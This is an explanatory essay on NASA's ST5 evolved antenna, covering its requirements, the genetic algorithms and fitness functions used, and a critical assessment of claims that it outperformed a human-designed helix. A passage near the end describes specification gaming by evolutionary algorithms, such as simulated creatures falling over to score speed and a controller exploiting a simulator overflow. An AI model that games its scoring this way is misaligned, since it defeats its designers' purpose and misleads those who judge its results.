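# NASA's ST5 evolved antenna as evidence that optimizers find solutions people miss

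## The mission, the antenna it needed and the idea of evolutionary search

The ST5 antenna is a small radio antenna of bent wire that flew on three NASA satellites in 2006. Its shape came from an evolutionary algorithm, a computer search that scores candidate designs and makes new ones by altering and combining the better ones. The odd-looking antenna worked, and people have cited it as evidence that automated search can find good solutions that human experts miss. NASA took this view too. Its *Evolved Antenna*, a page on the mission's website, said the shape looked strange because "most human antenna designers would never think of such a design". Jason Lohn, who led the work at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, told SpaceNews much the same before the launch.

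Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a trial of very small satellites under NASA's New Millennium Program, which tested new equipment in space so that later missions could rely on it. Carlisle and Webb's *Space Technology 5* describes three octagonal spacecraft, each weighing about 25 kg and measuring roughly 53 cm across and 48 cm high. A Pegasus rocket put them into orbit on 22 March 2006. They flew one behind another in the same orbit, measured the Earth's magnetic field and tested parts ranging from a miniature thruster to a low-voltage chip. NASA switched them off on 30 June 2006, after the planned 90 days.

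Satellites this small have little power for radio. The solar panels produced about 25 watts, and the transmitter's amplifier put out 1.5 watts. A splitter divided that output between two antennas, one on the top deck and one on the bottom, which together covered nearly every direction. One antenna came from the evolutionary algorithm, and the other was a contractor's conventional design. According to NASA's *Quick Facts*, the satellites communicated with the ground two or three times a day, for 10 to 30 minutes at a time.

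### What the antenna had to do

An antenna can send more of a transmitter's power in some directions than in others, but it cannot add power to the signal. Gain is the power it sends in a given direction divided by the power that an imaginary antenna radiating equally in all directions would send there from the same input. Engineers state this ratio in decibels, which are ten times its base-10 logarithm. At 0 decibels the antenna matches the imaginary one, at 3 it sends about twice as much power, and at −20 it sends a hundredth as much. Its gain is the same when it receives.

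Polarization describes how the electric field in a radio wave moves. In a linearly polarized wave, the field swings back and forth along a line. In a circularly polarized wave, it turns to the right or left as the wave travels. Linden (1997) explains in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* that an antenna for vertically polarized waves picks up nothing from a horizontally polarized one. A right-handed circular antenna picks up half the power of any linear wave whatever its tilt, all of a right-handed circular wave and none of a left-handed one. ST5 needed right-handed circular polarization. Its gain figures are therefore in dBic, decibels relative to an ideal circularly polarized antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The figures include only the right-handed part of the signal.

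The remaining terms concern the joint between the antenna and the cable that feeds it. Every electrical component has an impedance, measured in ohms, which describes how it responds to an alternating signal. Where two components with different impedances meet, part of the signal is reflected. Linden compares this to the surface of a pond, where even clean, still water shows a reflection because air and water have different impedances for light. In a cable, the reflected wave interferes with the outgoing one, so the voltage peaks higher at some points than at others. The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) is the highest of these peaks divided by the lowest. A value of 1 means no reflection.

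The original specification below appears in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) and in Linden, Hornby and colleagues. It was written when the satellites were to climb to about 35,000 km and communicate with a 34-metre dish. A later change of orbit added requirements.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain | at least 0 dBic at angles of 40 to 80 degrees, in every compass direction |
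| VSWR at the transmit frequency, 8470 MHz | under 1.2 |
| VSWR at the receive frequency, 7209.125 MHz | under 1.5 |
| Input impedance | 50 ohms at both frequencies |
| Mass | under 165 g |
| Size | within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide |

The ST5 papers measure the angle in the first row from straight up, although they call it "elevation", which ordinarily means height above the horizon. Zero degrees is directly above the satellite's deck and 90 degrees is level with it. The antenna therefore had to serve a broad ring of directions, from well away from the vertical to 10 degrees short of the horizontal. Its performance straight overhead did not matter at this stage. Mission managers also issued a list of "desired" values, which favoured directions closer to the horizontal: 0 dBic at 40 degrees, 2 at 80 and 4 at 90.

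Some of these requirements were mild. The ring from 40 to 80 degrees covers about 30 percent of the directions around the antenna, so a design that exactly met the gain requirement would need to put only about 30 percent of its power there. The size limit was also generous, at more than four wavelengths of the transmitted signal in each direction. The antenna that flew was only slightly bigger than a U.S. quarter, according to SpaceNews. The VSWR limits were much stricter. By Linden's rule of thumb, a VSWR of 3 is acceptable for many low-power uses, but engineers want less than 1.5 or 2 where power matters. A VSWR of 1.2 reflects less than 1 percent of the power, a VSWR of 1.5 reflects 4 percent, and a VSWR of 3 reflects 25 percent.

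Lohn and his co-workers attributed the difficulty to combining a wide beam, circular polarization and a wide range of frequencies in one antenna. Linden explains most of the reasons in his thesis. A circularly polarized wave is the sum of two fields at right angles, equal in strength and a quarter of a cycle out of step. An antenna can produce that balance well in one direction and lose it in another, because wires that cross at right angles when seen from above look different from the side. Linden writes that true circular polarization cannot be achieved over a wide range of angles, and that a good antenna only comes close.

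Having to work at two frequencies makes the design harder. An antenna's behaviour depends on its size relative to the wavelength, which is about 3.5 cm at ST5's transmit frequency and 4.2 cm at its receive frequency. A wire one wavelength long for the outgoing signal is therefore only 0.85 of a wavelength long for the incoming one. Antennas generally work best at a single frequency and get worse on either side of it. ST5's two frequencies are about 16 percent apart, and Linden considers a usable range of 10 percent good for many purposes and 20 percent very good. Many circularly polarized antennas also get their quarter-cycle delay from a phasing network, an extra circuit that needs precise manufacture and makes the antenna even more sensitive to frequency. Linden surveyed the helical and patch antennas then in use on the ground for satellite links and found them generally narrow in frequency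 range, dependent on such networks and somewhat directional.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An engineer designing an antenna like this normally starts from a known type, works out rough dimensions, simulates the result and adjusts it by experience. Linden objects that this procedure favours simple, often symmetrical shapes that "make sense", and that other shapes may do as well or better. He cites people who make television aerials out of coat hangers and aluminium foil. They know no theory and bend the material while watching only the picture, but they sometimes get good reception.

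An evolutionary algorithm works similarly, but it tests many candidates in a computer model instead of one coat hanger on a television. Linden's work in the 1990s on what he called the crooked-wire genetic antenna is a simpler example than the ST5 project, with a similar aim. He used a genetic algorithm, one kind of evolutionary algorithm, to look for an antenna that would cover almost the whole sky evenly with right-handed circular polarization at 1600 MHz.

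The first step is to write a design as a string of numbers. In Linden's example, the list 1, 11, 8.5, 20 can stand for a sheet of white paper, 11 inches by 8.5, of standard weight, once everyone agrees on the order and the units. His antenna consisted of seven straight wires joined end to end inside a cube half a wavelength on a side. The string gave the position of the end of each wire, with 32 possible values along each of three axes. This takes 105 binary digits, which allow about 4 × 10³¹ different strings. These make up the search space, the set of designs the algorithm can produce.

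The program then drew 500 strings at random. For each one a simulator, a program that solves the equations of electromagnetism approximately for a given arrangement of wires, calculated the gain in about 1,200 directions, and a fitness function reduced all those values to one score:

score = Σ (gain in each direction − average gain)²

A perfectly even pattern would score zero, so lower was better, as in the later ST5 work. After scoring the designs, the program selected half of the population to carry over to the next generation and replaced the rest with new designs. Each new string combined digits from two parents, which is recombination, and the program flipped a few digits at random, which is mutation. It then simulated and scored the new designs and selected again, repeating the cycle for 90 generations. Linden likens the process to breeding racehorses, with the simulator as the racetrack.

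This loop relies on the simulator, the fitness function and the engineer's decision about which shapes the string can express, without any understanding of why a given antenna works. A gap in any of those three can show up in the result. When Linden evolved more conventional antennas for high gain, he found that qualities he had left out of the fitness function often came out worse than an engineer would want. He also warned that a simulator which treats wires as perfect conductors can predict a gain for a small antenna that no real metal could deliver. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best design either, as *Genetically synthesized supergain broadband wire-bundle antenna*, a recent paper on another evolved antenna, concedes.

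Selection improves considerably on random guessing. Linden simulated more than 360,000 random seven-wire antennas. Their typical score was around 22,000, and he regarded anything up to about 800 as acceptable. Extrapolating from the spread of the scores, he estimated that one random design in some 600 trillion would pass. That estimate depends on the extreme tail of a fitted curve and need not be taken literally. The 53 best random designs, which scored below 4,000, gave a more useful comparison. Linden improved each of them by hill climbing (making small random changes and keeping those that help), and about a quarter reached an acceptable score. This took over 27,000 simulations for each success, against about 9,000 for the genetic algorithm. Hill climbing, a fairly crude method, therefore also worked, but the genetic algorithm was about three times as efficient.

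Bruce Blevins, of the New Mexico State University laboratory that built ST5's conventional antenna, estimated in *Computer scientists at NASA are building software programs that design hardware* that an experienced designer would need 12 years of full-time work to go through 100,000 candidates, or about 30 a day. In practice, designers rule out most possibilities without trying them. This saves time, but it might also cause them to miss a good antenna with an unpromising shape.

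### Evolved antennas before ST5

Researchers used computers to find unfamiliar shapes for antenna wires before anyone applied evolution to the task. Linden credits Landstorfer and Sacher with using more conventional optimization methods, before 1985, to find curved wires that he calls "very unusual and effective". The computers of the time limited them to flat shapes with few variables, and each search began from a straight wire.

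Evolutionary methods reached the field in the early 1990s. The ST5 team's papers cite a 1993 article by Michielssen and colleagues on coatings that absorb microwaves, rather than on antennas. Haupt's *Thinned arrays using genetic algorithms* (1994) applied the approach to antenna arrays, regular grids of many small antennas working together. The algorithm selected which elements to turn off so that the array would radiate less in unwanted directions, but it did not change the elements themselves. Most of the early antenna work also concerned arrays. Linden reviewed roughly 70 papers on optimizing electromagnetic designs since 1990, of which 29 concerned antennas, and 18 of those were about arrays.

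Edward Altshuler, an antenna designer, and Linden gave the algorithm control over the shape of the wire. Their patent, *Process for the design of antennas using genetic algorithms* (Altshuler and Linden, 1998), covers the crooked-wire antenna. In it they remark on the antenna's "very weird shape" and say they are fairly confident that no human designer would have reached it by analysis, an argument that ST5 later made famous. Altshuler had some authority to say this, since he had earlier patented an antenna for similar coverage that he designed by hand, from experience and intuition. But a patent application has to persuade an examiner that the invention is not obvious, so both men had a reason to put the point strongly.

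The seven-wire antenna was also built and tested. Its gain over the required part of the sky varied by less than 4 decibels in simulation and by about 6 decibels in the test chamber. Linden attributed most of the difference to the metal sheet under the antenna, which was 1.2 metres square in the chamber and infinite in the simulation.

Linden later joined the ST5 team, bringing a method that had been producing crooked antennas for about a decade. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe their design as the first computer-evolved antenna used in any application and the first computer-evolved hardware in space. Carlisle and Webb, of the NASA centre that ran the mission, agree that no evolved hardware had flown before, and report that the satellites used these antennas extensively and that they "performed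 very well".

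## How the two antennas were evolved

The antenna that flew was the team's second design for ST5. The first, ST5-3-10, was being tested for flight clearance when the mission changed orbit, and it could not meet the new requirements. Both designs came from the cycle of scoring, selection and mutation described above. The main differences between them result from choices the engineers made before each search began.

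For the first design, Lohn and colleagues relied on their experience with wire antennas and chose a monopole, an antenna that stands on a metal surface and connects to its cable at the base. It had four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next, so the program evolved one arm and then added three rotated copies. Rotation preserves the direction of any twist in the arm, whereas mirroring would reverse it, so all four arms favour waves of the same handedness.

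The team ran two genetic algorithms, which described an arm in different ways and scored it by different fitness functions.

### An arm as a list of coordinates

In the simpler algorithm, an arm was a chain of straight wires without forks. Three coordinates specified the end of each wire, so an arm of four wires took 12 numbers. Linden's earlier seven-wire antenna used a similar encoding, but with binary digits instead of decimal numbers.

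The population held 50 designs, half of which survived into each new generation. The mutation rate was 1 percent, and a mutation usually shifted a number by about a tenth of its permitted range or less. A run ended after 100 generations, or sooner if the best score had not improved for 40 generations or the average score had not improved for 10. A full run would test only about 2,500 designs.

The fitness function looked at directions between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, at both of the mission's frequencies. Wherever the gain was below 3 dBic, it squared the shortfall and added it to the total:

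score = Σ (3 − gain)², over all directions where the gain is below 3 dBic

The target of 3 dBic was well above the mission's requirement of 0 dBic. To reach it throughout the ring, an antenna would have to put about 60 percent of its power there, instead of the 30 percent needed for 0 dBic. The score squared each shortfall, so a direction 4 decibels below the target was penalised 16 times as much as one that was 1 decibel below. The score did not include VSWR, so this search did not favour antennas that reflected little of the signal.

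### An arm as a set of building instructions

The second algorithm stored a small program for building the wires instead of their positions, an approach that Linden, Hornby and colleagues had adapted from earlier work on robots made of rods. The commands resemble those of LOGO, a programming language in which a "turtle" draws lines by moving forward and turning. Here the turtle moves in three dimensions. The command *forward* adds a wire of a given length and moves the turtle to its far end. The commands *rotate-x*, *rotate-y* and *rotate-z* each turn the turtle about one axis without adding wire.

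Every arm began with a wire 0.4 cm long, pointing straight up. In one of the paper's examples, the program turns by 30 degrees and adds a wire 1 cm long. It then splits into two sub-programs that each turn and add another wire, so the arm forks at that point. The commands therefore form a tree, and the number of wires is not fixed in advance. The engineers required each arm to stay within its own quarter of the space around the vertical axis, and they set one wire thickness for a whole run.

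This algorithm used a population of 200 and a mutation rate of 50 percent. The program it produced for ST5-3-10 was far longer than necessary to build an arm with a single fork. Two rotations are enough to point a wire in any direction, but the evolved program has up to a dozen in a row. The fitness function measured only the finished antenna, so it didn't penalize useless commands.

### Scoring a design

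The branching algorithm multiplied three terms together, and lower scores were again better:

F = VSWR term × gain term × outlier term

For the VSWR term, the program adjusted the value at each frequency and multiplied the two results. At the transmit frequency, it added twice any excess over 1.15 to the VSWR. At the receive frequency, the threshold was 1.25. Any value below 1.1 counted as 1.1, so improving the match further did not improve the score. The thresholds were stricter than the mission's limits of 1.2 and 1.5, so a design that only just met those limits was still penalized.

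The gain term covered 792 directions (11 angles from 40 to 90 degrees, each at 72 points of the compass). It was 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic, a threshold set half a decibel above the requirement to allow for errors in the simulation. The outlier term was 1 plus 0.1 for each direction with gain below 0.01 dBic, so it in effect counted the directions in which the antenna failed.

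Here is the calculation for an antenna with invented figures. Its VSWR is 1.3 at the transmit frequency and 1.2 at the receive frequency. Its gain is −0.5 dBic in ten directions and above 0.5 dBic in all the others.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit VSWR, adjusted | 1.3 + 2 × (1.3 − 1.15) | 1.6 |
| Receive VSWR, adjusted | under 1.25, so unchanged | 1.2 |
| VSWR term | 1.6 × 1.2 | 1.92 |
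| Gain term | 1 + 0.1 × (10 × 1.0) | 2 |
| Outlier term | 1 + 0.1 × 10 | 2 |
| F | 1.92 × 2 × 2 | 7.68 |

The best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1, or 1.21. If a mutation raised the ten weak directions to 0.5 dBic and changed nothing else, the score would drop to 1.92. A perfect VSWR would lower it only to 4.84. So for this antenna, selection would favour raising the gain in those weak directions.

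The two gain-related terms overlap, but they act differently near the requirement. A direction with a gain of −0.1 dBic adds 0.06 to the gain term and 0.1 to the outlier term. Raising the gain by 0.2 decibels reduces the first amount to 0.04 and the second to zero. The outlier term therefore increased the benefit of raising each direction's gain above the mission's requirement.

### Errors added on purpose

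Nobody can bend a wire to exactly the angle in a computer file, so a design that works only at that angle will score well in simulation but perform poorly when built. To avoid such designs, the branching algorithm simulated each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept only the worst score.

Suppose that one design scores 1.5 as drawn but 6 when a joint is slightly off, and that another scores 2 as drawn and never worse than 2.5. A search that simulated designs only as drawn would select the first, while the ST5 search, which also simulated them with small errors, would have selected the second. This required several simulations for every candidate.

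Lohn and colleagues noticed that antennas evolved with these errors also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that a small change in frequency affects an antenna much as a small change in all its dimensions would, and these designs had evolved to tolerate some such changes.

### Simulation and computing time

The simulator was the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4 (NEC4), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It divides the wires into short pieces, solves for the currents in all the pieces at once, and adds up the waves they radiate.

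The satellite's body is 13 to 15 wavelengths across, and simulating that much metal for every candidate would have taken too long. The engineers replaced it with an infinite flat metal surface, which is much easier to calculate because it acts as a perfect mirror. They then checked promising designs on a finite surface with the shape and size of the satellite's top deck. Lohn gave a simpler account in *Computer scientists at NASA are building software programs that design hardware*, saying that the software designed the antenna as if it were bolted to the spacecraft, but the ST5 runs used the spacecraft's real dimensions only in the later check.

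A run took 6 to 10 hours on 35 networked PCs. The first runs started from random designs, and the engineers later restarted the search by hand from the best designs of earlier runs. Publicity for the mission gave larger figures. SpaceNews reported that the software ran on 120 PCs and examined "millions" of designs, and NASA described an algorithm "running for days on a supercomputer". These figures could be totals for many runs. Thirty-five PCs provide about 1.3 million seconds of computing time in ten hours, so a single run could cover millions of designs only if each took a fraction of a second. Linden and colleagues thank a NASA facility for time on Columbia, a supercomputer with 10,000 processors, but their paper also covers an antenna for another satellite and does not specify which project used Columbia.

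### The first result

The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, ST5-3-10 from the branching one and ST5-4W-03 from the other. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, report that the two antennas performed very similarly. Since the algorithms used very different encodings and fitness functions, this suggests that a good result did not depend on the details of either. The evidence is thin, however, because the team was trying to meet the specification and did not try to compare the algorithms with each other or with other search methods. It also collected no statistics over repeated runs, so its papers do not show how often a run failed.

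Engineers measured ST5-3-10 at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues call the antenna fully compliant with the mission's requirements, although its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass once they had corrected the mismatch.

The lowest gain also fell steeply within about 20 degrees of the vertical. The specification ignored those directions, and so did both fitness functions.

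### A lower orbit and a new search space

The mission switched to a different launch vehicle, which put the satellites into a much lower orbit (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005, *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology*). The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic from 0 to 40 degrees. To meet this modest requirement, it had to send about a third as much power in those directions as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. ST5-3-10 could not do this, and neither could any other antenna of its type.

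The antenna's symmetry prevents it from radiating straight up, whatever shape its four identical arms take. All four arms connect to the cable at the same point, so their currents rise and fall together. When current in one arm flows north, an equal current in the opposite arm flows south, and their radiation cancels directly overhead. The same holds for the east–west pair. Vertical currents do not help, because a wire radiates nothing along its own length. The gain straight up is therefore zero, or minus infinity in decibels. A phasing network that feeds the four arms a quarter of a cycle apart would avoid the cancellation, but the evolved design did not use one.

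The engineers saw this and changed the form to a single arm. They also ruled out branches because they had found branching antennas hard to build precisely enough.

Giving up the four arms removed a symmetry that had partly kept the antenna's pattern even. A four-armed antenna's pattern repeats every quarter turn, while a single crooked wire's can be much stronger on one side than on the other. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, so a lopsided antenna would have made the signal rise and fall every second and a half. To encourage evenness, the engineers replaced the outlier term in the score with a smoothness term, based on the standard deviation of the gain around the compass at each angle from the vertical.

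They left the VSWR term alone and rewrote the gain term, with a separate target and weight for each angle:

| Angle from vertical | Target gain | Steeper penalty below | Weight at transmit frequency | Weight at receive frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 35 degrees | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 40 to 80 degrees | 2 dBic | 0 dBic | 3 to 4, highest at 70 degrees | 1 |
| 85 and 90 degrees | −3 dBic | −5 dBic | 0.2 | 0.05 |

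The program added one point for each decibel between the target and the second threshold, and three for each decibel below that threshold. It then multiplied the total by the weight. For example, a gain of −1 dBic at the transmit frequency, again an invented figure, gets five points, two for the two decibels down to the threshold and three for the one below it. After weighting, the penalty is 20 at 70 degrees and 2 at 20 degrees.

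The target gain overhead was thus much higher than the −5 dBic that the mission required, but the penalty for missing it was small. The smoothness term used the same weights. These figures reflect an engineering judgment about which failures mattered most rather than requirements in the specification.

In *Evolution, Re-evolution, and Prototype of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology* (2005), Lohn, Hornby and Linden report that they designed and built two new antennas within a month of the change in requirements, both with acceptable performance. One of them, ST5-33-142-7, passed its tests at Goddard and went into space. The researchers see this work as evidence that evolutionary design can adapt to new requirements "quickly and with minimal human effort".

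The speed is impressive, though it relied on software that had taken two years to develop, according to SpaceNews. The human work was also more important than its duration suggests. Hornby and colleagues summarize the redesign as "adjusting our fitness function", but it also required a new search space. No antenna in the original space had any gain straight up, so the algorithm could never have found one that complied. The program could not leave that space, so people had to work out why it contained no solution and define a new space.

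### Who decided what

Lohn told NASA's writers that one gives the computer its instructions and "out spits the design you want". The same article compares starting an evolutionary algorithm to an art form, because the programmer has so many parameters to set. Globus, Linden and Lohn write in *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element* that someone must first define how to represent a design, how to make new designs from old ones, and how to score them. In the later phased array project, the engineers left less of the design to the search than on ST5. They chose a known type of antenna, a row of crossed wires along a central axis, and used the search to set only its height and the sizes and spacing of the crosses.

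For the ST5 antennas, the engineers decided:

- the general form, which was four identical arms at first and then a single arm without forks
- the encoding, the thickness of the wire and the limits on its size
- the targets, thresholds and weights in the fitness functions
- the simulator, the infinite metal surface and the random manufacturing errors
- the population sizes and mutation rates, when to restart a run, and which designs to build

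The search decided:

- the length and direction of each wire in the arm
- in the branching runs for the first antenna, the number of wires and the position of any forks

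## Whether the antenna beat the human design, and whether it was surprising

An evolutionary algorithm has no intentions, so whether its products can be creative depends on the definition. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of evolutionary algorithms whose results surprised their own programmers. It uses what creativity researchers call the standard definition, by which a creative result is both original and effective. For ST5, effectiveness is easier to judge than originality, because a second team designed an antenna for the same satellites by hand.

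### The contractor's helix

NASA hired the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University to design and build the mission's antennas. According to Lohn, Hornby and Linden, the laboratory won the work over several other bidders. Its engineers relied on their experience and on ordinary antenna-design software. The evolutionary team worked independently at the same time, and Lohn and colleagues later said they were fortunate to have the comparison.

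The laboratory chose a quadrifilar helix, an antenna of four wires wound in a spiral. According to Lohn and colleagues, the managers were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to their "desired" values, which called for the highest gain near the horizontal, and the laboratory designed the helix to do this. The evolutionary team did not try to reach those values with ST5-3-10, so the two teams were designing for different targets.

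| | Evolved antenna ST5-3-10 | Contractor's helix |
|---|---|---|
| Design target | the required gain, with a small margin | the "desired" gain, highest near the horizontal |
| Directions of high gain | a wide range, at about 2 to 4 dBic | about 75 to 90 degrees, at the transmit frequency |
| Phasing circuit | none | needed |
| Work up to the first prototype | about 3 person-months | about 5 person-months |

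The wider range of high gain would let a satellite send data at its full rate from more positions, which might save power. The simpler feed was a more definite advantage, because the evolved antenna's shape alone produced the circularly polarized wave for which the helix needed a phasing circuit. Simulations suggested that the evolved antenna could also work without a matching network, a circuit that reduces reflections, if the engineers slightly altered the point where the cable joined it. However, the team acknowledged that ST5-3-10 was "slightly difficult" to make without machines that bend and solder wire automatically.

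The labour figures leave out the time spent developing the software. SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* credits four computer scientists with two years' work on the evolutionary program. If all four worked on it full time, that comes to 96 person-months. At a saving of two person-months per antenna, they would have had to design 48 antennas to recover that time. The contractor's five months also exclude the time spent developing its design software and training its engineers. The figures therefore compare the labour each group needed for one more antenna once it had its tools.

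### Measurements on the mock-up

Each satellite used two antennas at once, so how well the pair performed mattered more than how well either did alone. Linden and colleagues report tests of different pairs on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two helices were 38 percent efficient, a helix and an evolved antenna 80 percent, and two evolved antennas 93 percent.

These are the most striking figures in the comparison, but they are hard to interpret because the researchers do not define efficiency. Engineers normally use the word for the share of the power entering an antenna that it radiates. In that sense, the satellite's 1.5-watt amplifier would have produced about 0.6 watts of radio waves through two helices, 1.2 watts through the mixed pair and 1.4 watts through two evolved antennas. But it would be strange for mission managers to accept a helix that wasted 62 percent of its power. The mixed pair's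 reported efficiency of 80 percent also fits this definition poorly, because with half the power going to each antenna, it should be about 66 percent, halfway between the other two figures.

The percentages may instead describe how much power went in useful directions with the right polarization. Two antennas sending the same signal interfere where their patterns overlap, which strengthens the signal in some directions and weakens it in others. The helix radiated strongly towards the horizontal, where the patterns of the top and bottom antennas meet, so two helices may have interfered more than the other pairs did. This is a guess, but if it is right, the 38 percent reflects a poor pairing and is weak evidence of how well a single helix works.

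It is also unclear which evolved antenna the team measured. The published plots show the patterns of two helices and of a helix paired with a design called ST5-104.33. That name matches neither ST5-3-10, the antenna from the first search, nor ST5-33-142-7, the one that flew. ST5-104.33 may be the other antenna that the team built after the change of orbit. Its results are encouraging for evolved antennas of this kind, but the flown design might not have produced the same figures.

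### "Comparable" or "outperformed"

The team's description of how its antennas compared with the helix changed over time. In *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2004), Lohn, Hornby and Linden called their first two antennas, ST5-3-10 and ST5-4W-03, comparable in performance to the helix, and they used the same word in 2008. In 2011, Hornby and colleagues wrote that both antennas had "outperformed" it. The change cannot reflect a better design, because all these statements concern the same two prototypes. The mock-up tests do not explain it well either. The team published those tests in 2006 but still wrote "comparable" in 2008, and the only evolved design named in the plots is a different one.

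The researchers had made a bolder claim in 2004, when they entered the work for the human-competitive awards. These awards are for automatically produced results that match or beat human experts' results on the same problem, and entrants must identify which of eight published criteria their result satisfies. Lohn and colleagues justified two of the criteria by stating that the contractor's antenna did not meet the mission requirements and theirs did. In the abstract they submitted with this statement, they called the antennas comparable.

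The two descriptions are compatible, but the entry omits the important fact that the helix's designers were working towards the desired gain pattern, with the managers' consent, which is why the helix did not strictly meet the required one. The team behind the evolved antenna was more lenient towards its own prototype. It blamed the test equipment for the prototype's slightly high VSWR and counted the antenna as compliant.

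It is therefore safer to call the first two antennas "comparable" to the helix. They covered the required directions better and needed fewer parts, but the helix was stronger near the horizontal, where the managers had wanted extra gain.

Each satellite flew with one evolved antenna and one helix, as W. Langdon notes in a bibliography entry for Hornby and colleagues. On the mock-up, replacing one of two helices with an evolved antenna gave about three-quarters as much improvement as replacing both.

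The successful flight shows that the evolved antenna was effective, but not that it was better than the helix. Effectiveness is one of the two conditions in the definition of creativity. The transmitter fed both antennas through a splitter, so comparing them in orbit would require separating their contributions to the signal received on the ground.

### Whether an expert would have thought of it

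Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations based on intuition, past experience or theory, so the same antenna can surprise one person and not another.

Lohn expected the four-armed antenna to surprise almost everyone. Holding it up for NASA's writers, he said that "no human would build an antenna as crazy as this". Lohn and colleagues wrote more cautiously in their technical paper that expert designers would "likely not produce" such a structure.

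Nobody tested this claim. A test would give the same specification to several experienced designers and check whether any of them proposed a crooked wire. The closest comparison is the helix designed by the contractor's engineers, but they were a single team aiming at a different gain pattern. Their choice also does not show that nobody there thought of a crooked wire. A designer might think of one and reject it because its behaviour is hard to calculate by hand or its shape is hard to justify to a customer.

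Bruce Blevins, of the contractor's laboratory, estimated that a designer would need 12 years to try 100,000 candidates. This estimate concerns speed rather than imagination. He told NASA that even after 12 years there was "no guarantee" of a design as good as the evolved one, which was generous, since his laboratory had built the rival antenna. He was also interested in learning the technique, and later co-wrote a paper with the NASA team on the redesign for the lower orbit (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005).

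Finding a good antenna may take far fewer than 100,000 attempts. The team's simpler algorithm produced ST5-4W-03, which performed about as well as the antenna from the more elaborate search. A full run of this algorithm tested about 2,500 designs, which a person working at Blevins's rate could get through in less than four months. The team did many runs, though, so it tested more designs than that in total.

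The crooked shape can't have surprised the team much. Linden had been evolving crooked wires for about a decade, and he and Altshuler had patented one. NASA's mission page calls the unusual shape "expected". One reason to expect it is the way the algorithms describe an antenna. A list of freely chosen coordinates can represent a neat, regular arm, but the vast majority of such lists represent irregular ones. Whatever the search found was therefore likely to look odd, so only the antenna's performance shows that the search did something difficult.

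Lehman and colleagues recount a similar case involving small robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built robots with two wheels and two light sensors and evolved the strength of the connections between them. They wanted to know whether evolution would find a well-known arrangement in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel, so that the robot steers towards a light. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning in lopsided circles, and some backed into it. The researchers found that spinning solutions took up a very large part of the search space and the well-known arrangement a tiny part. Spinning also worked better at high speeds and coped better with small differences between robots. A solution that looks bizarre to a person can therefore be both common in the search space and good at the task.

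The antenna's originality is therefore a matter of degree. The exact shape of ST5-33-142-7 was new, but so are the shapes of most randomly bent wires. It was a single crooked wire standing on a metal surface, a type of antenna that closely resembled Linden's seven-wire antenna from the 1990s. An engineer used to helices and patches would have found it new and probably surprising. Its makers already knew the type, although they could not have predicted where the bends would be.

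### Other surprises from evolutionary algorithms

Lehman and colleagues sort their stories into four groups:

| Kind of surprise | Example |
|---|---|
| A design scores well but defeats the programmer's purpose ("selection gone wild") | Simulated creatures, scored on their average speed over the ground, grew tall and fell over instead of walking. |
| A design exploits an error in the software or hardware ("unintended debugging") | A controller for stopping aircraft produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. |
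| A valid solution exceeds the programmer's expectations | A simulated six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground. It turned over and walked on its elbows. |
| A design resembles something in nature | Soft simulated robots evolved opposing muscles and crawled like inchworms. |

The ST5 antenna is not among these stories. We can infer little about its merits from this, because Lehman and colleagues collected the stories by appealing to researchers on mailing lists. They received more than 90 submissions, published about thirty and made the contributors co-authors. Lohn, Hornby and Linden are not among them. If included, the antenna would have belonged with the valid solutions that exceed expectations, though it mostly exceeded the expectations of people outside the team.

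The first group in the table consists of examples of what AI researchers now call specification gaming. In one, Christian Gagné and his co-workers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses. The resulting design met the formal specification and was twice as good as the likely best designs from an earlier, non-evolutionary search, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification had not ruled this out, presumably because no optical engineer would have considered it. The ST5 specification did limit the antenna's size, and people could build the resulting antenna, test it and attach it to a satellite.

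Strangeness alone does not distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out how underground rocks were arranged from the echoes of controlled explosions. The algorithm found layouts with very high scores, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said anyone with even slight experience of such data would see that they were impossible. An antenna designer might have wrongly dismissed the bent wire just as quickly. The engineers could tell that the antenna worked because they measured a prototype in a test chamber. Their measurements also made it unlikely that its score came from an error in the simulator, as the score of the aircraft controller in the table did.

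A circuit evolved by Adrian Thompson is a closer match, because it too was a valid solution. Thompson used a chip whose internal connections a computer can rearrange, and evolved the circuit to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. Lehman and colleagues point out that he had hoped for this result and that it was no great surprise in itself. The surprise came when he studied how the circuit worked. When he disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. It apparently used subtle electromagnetic effects between components, which a human designer would not have considered.

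Thompson's circuit, however, depended on peculiarities of the chip on which it had evolved, and it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory. The ST5 engineers guarded against part of this problem by including small manufacturing errors in their simulations, and copies of their final antenna worked on three satellites.

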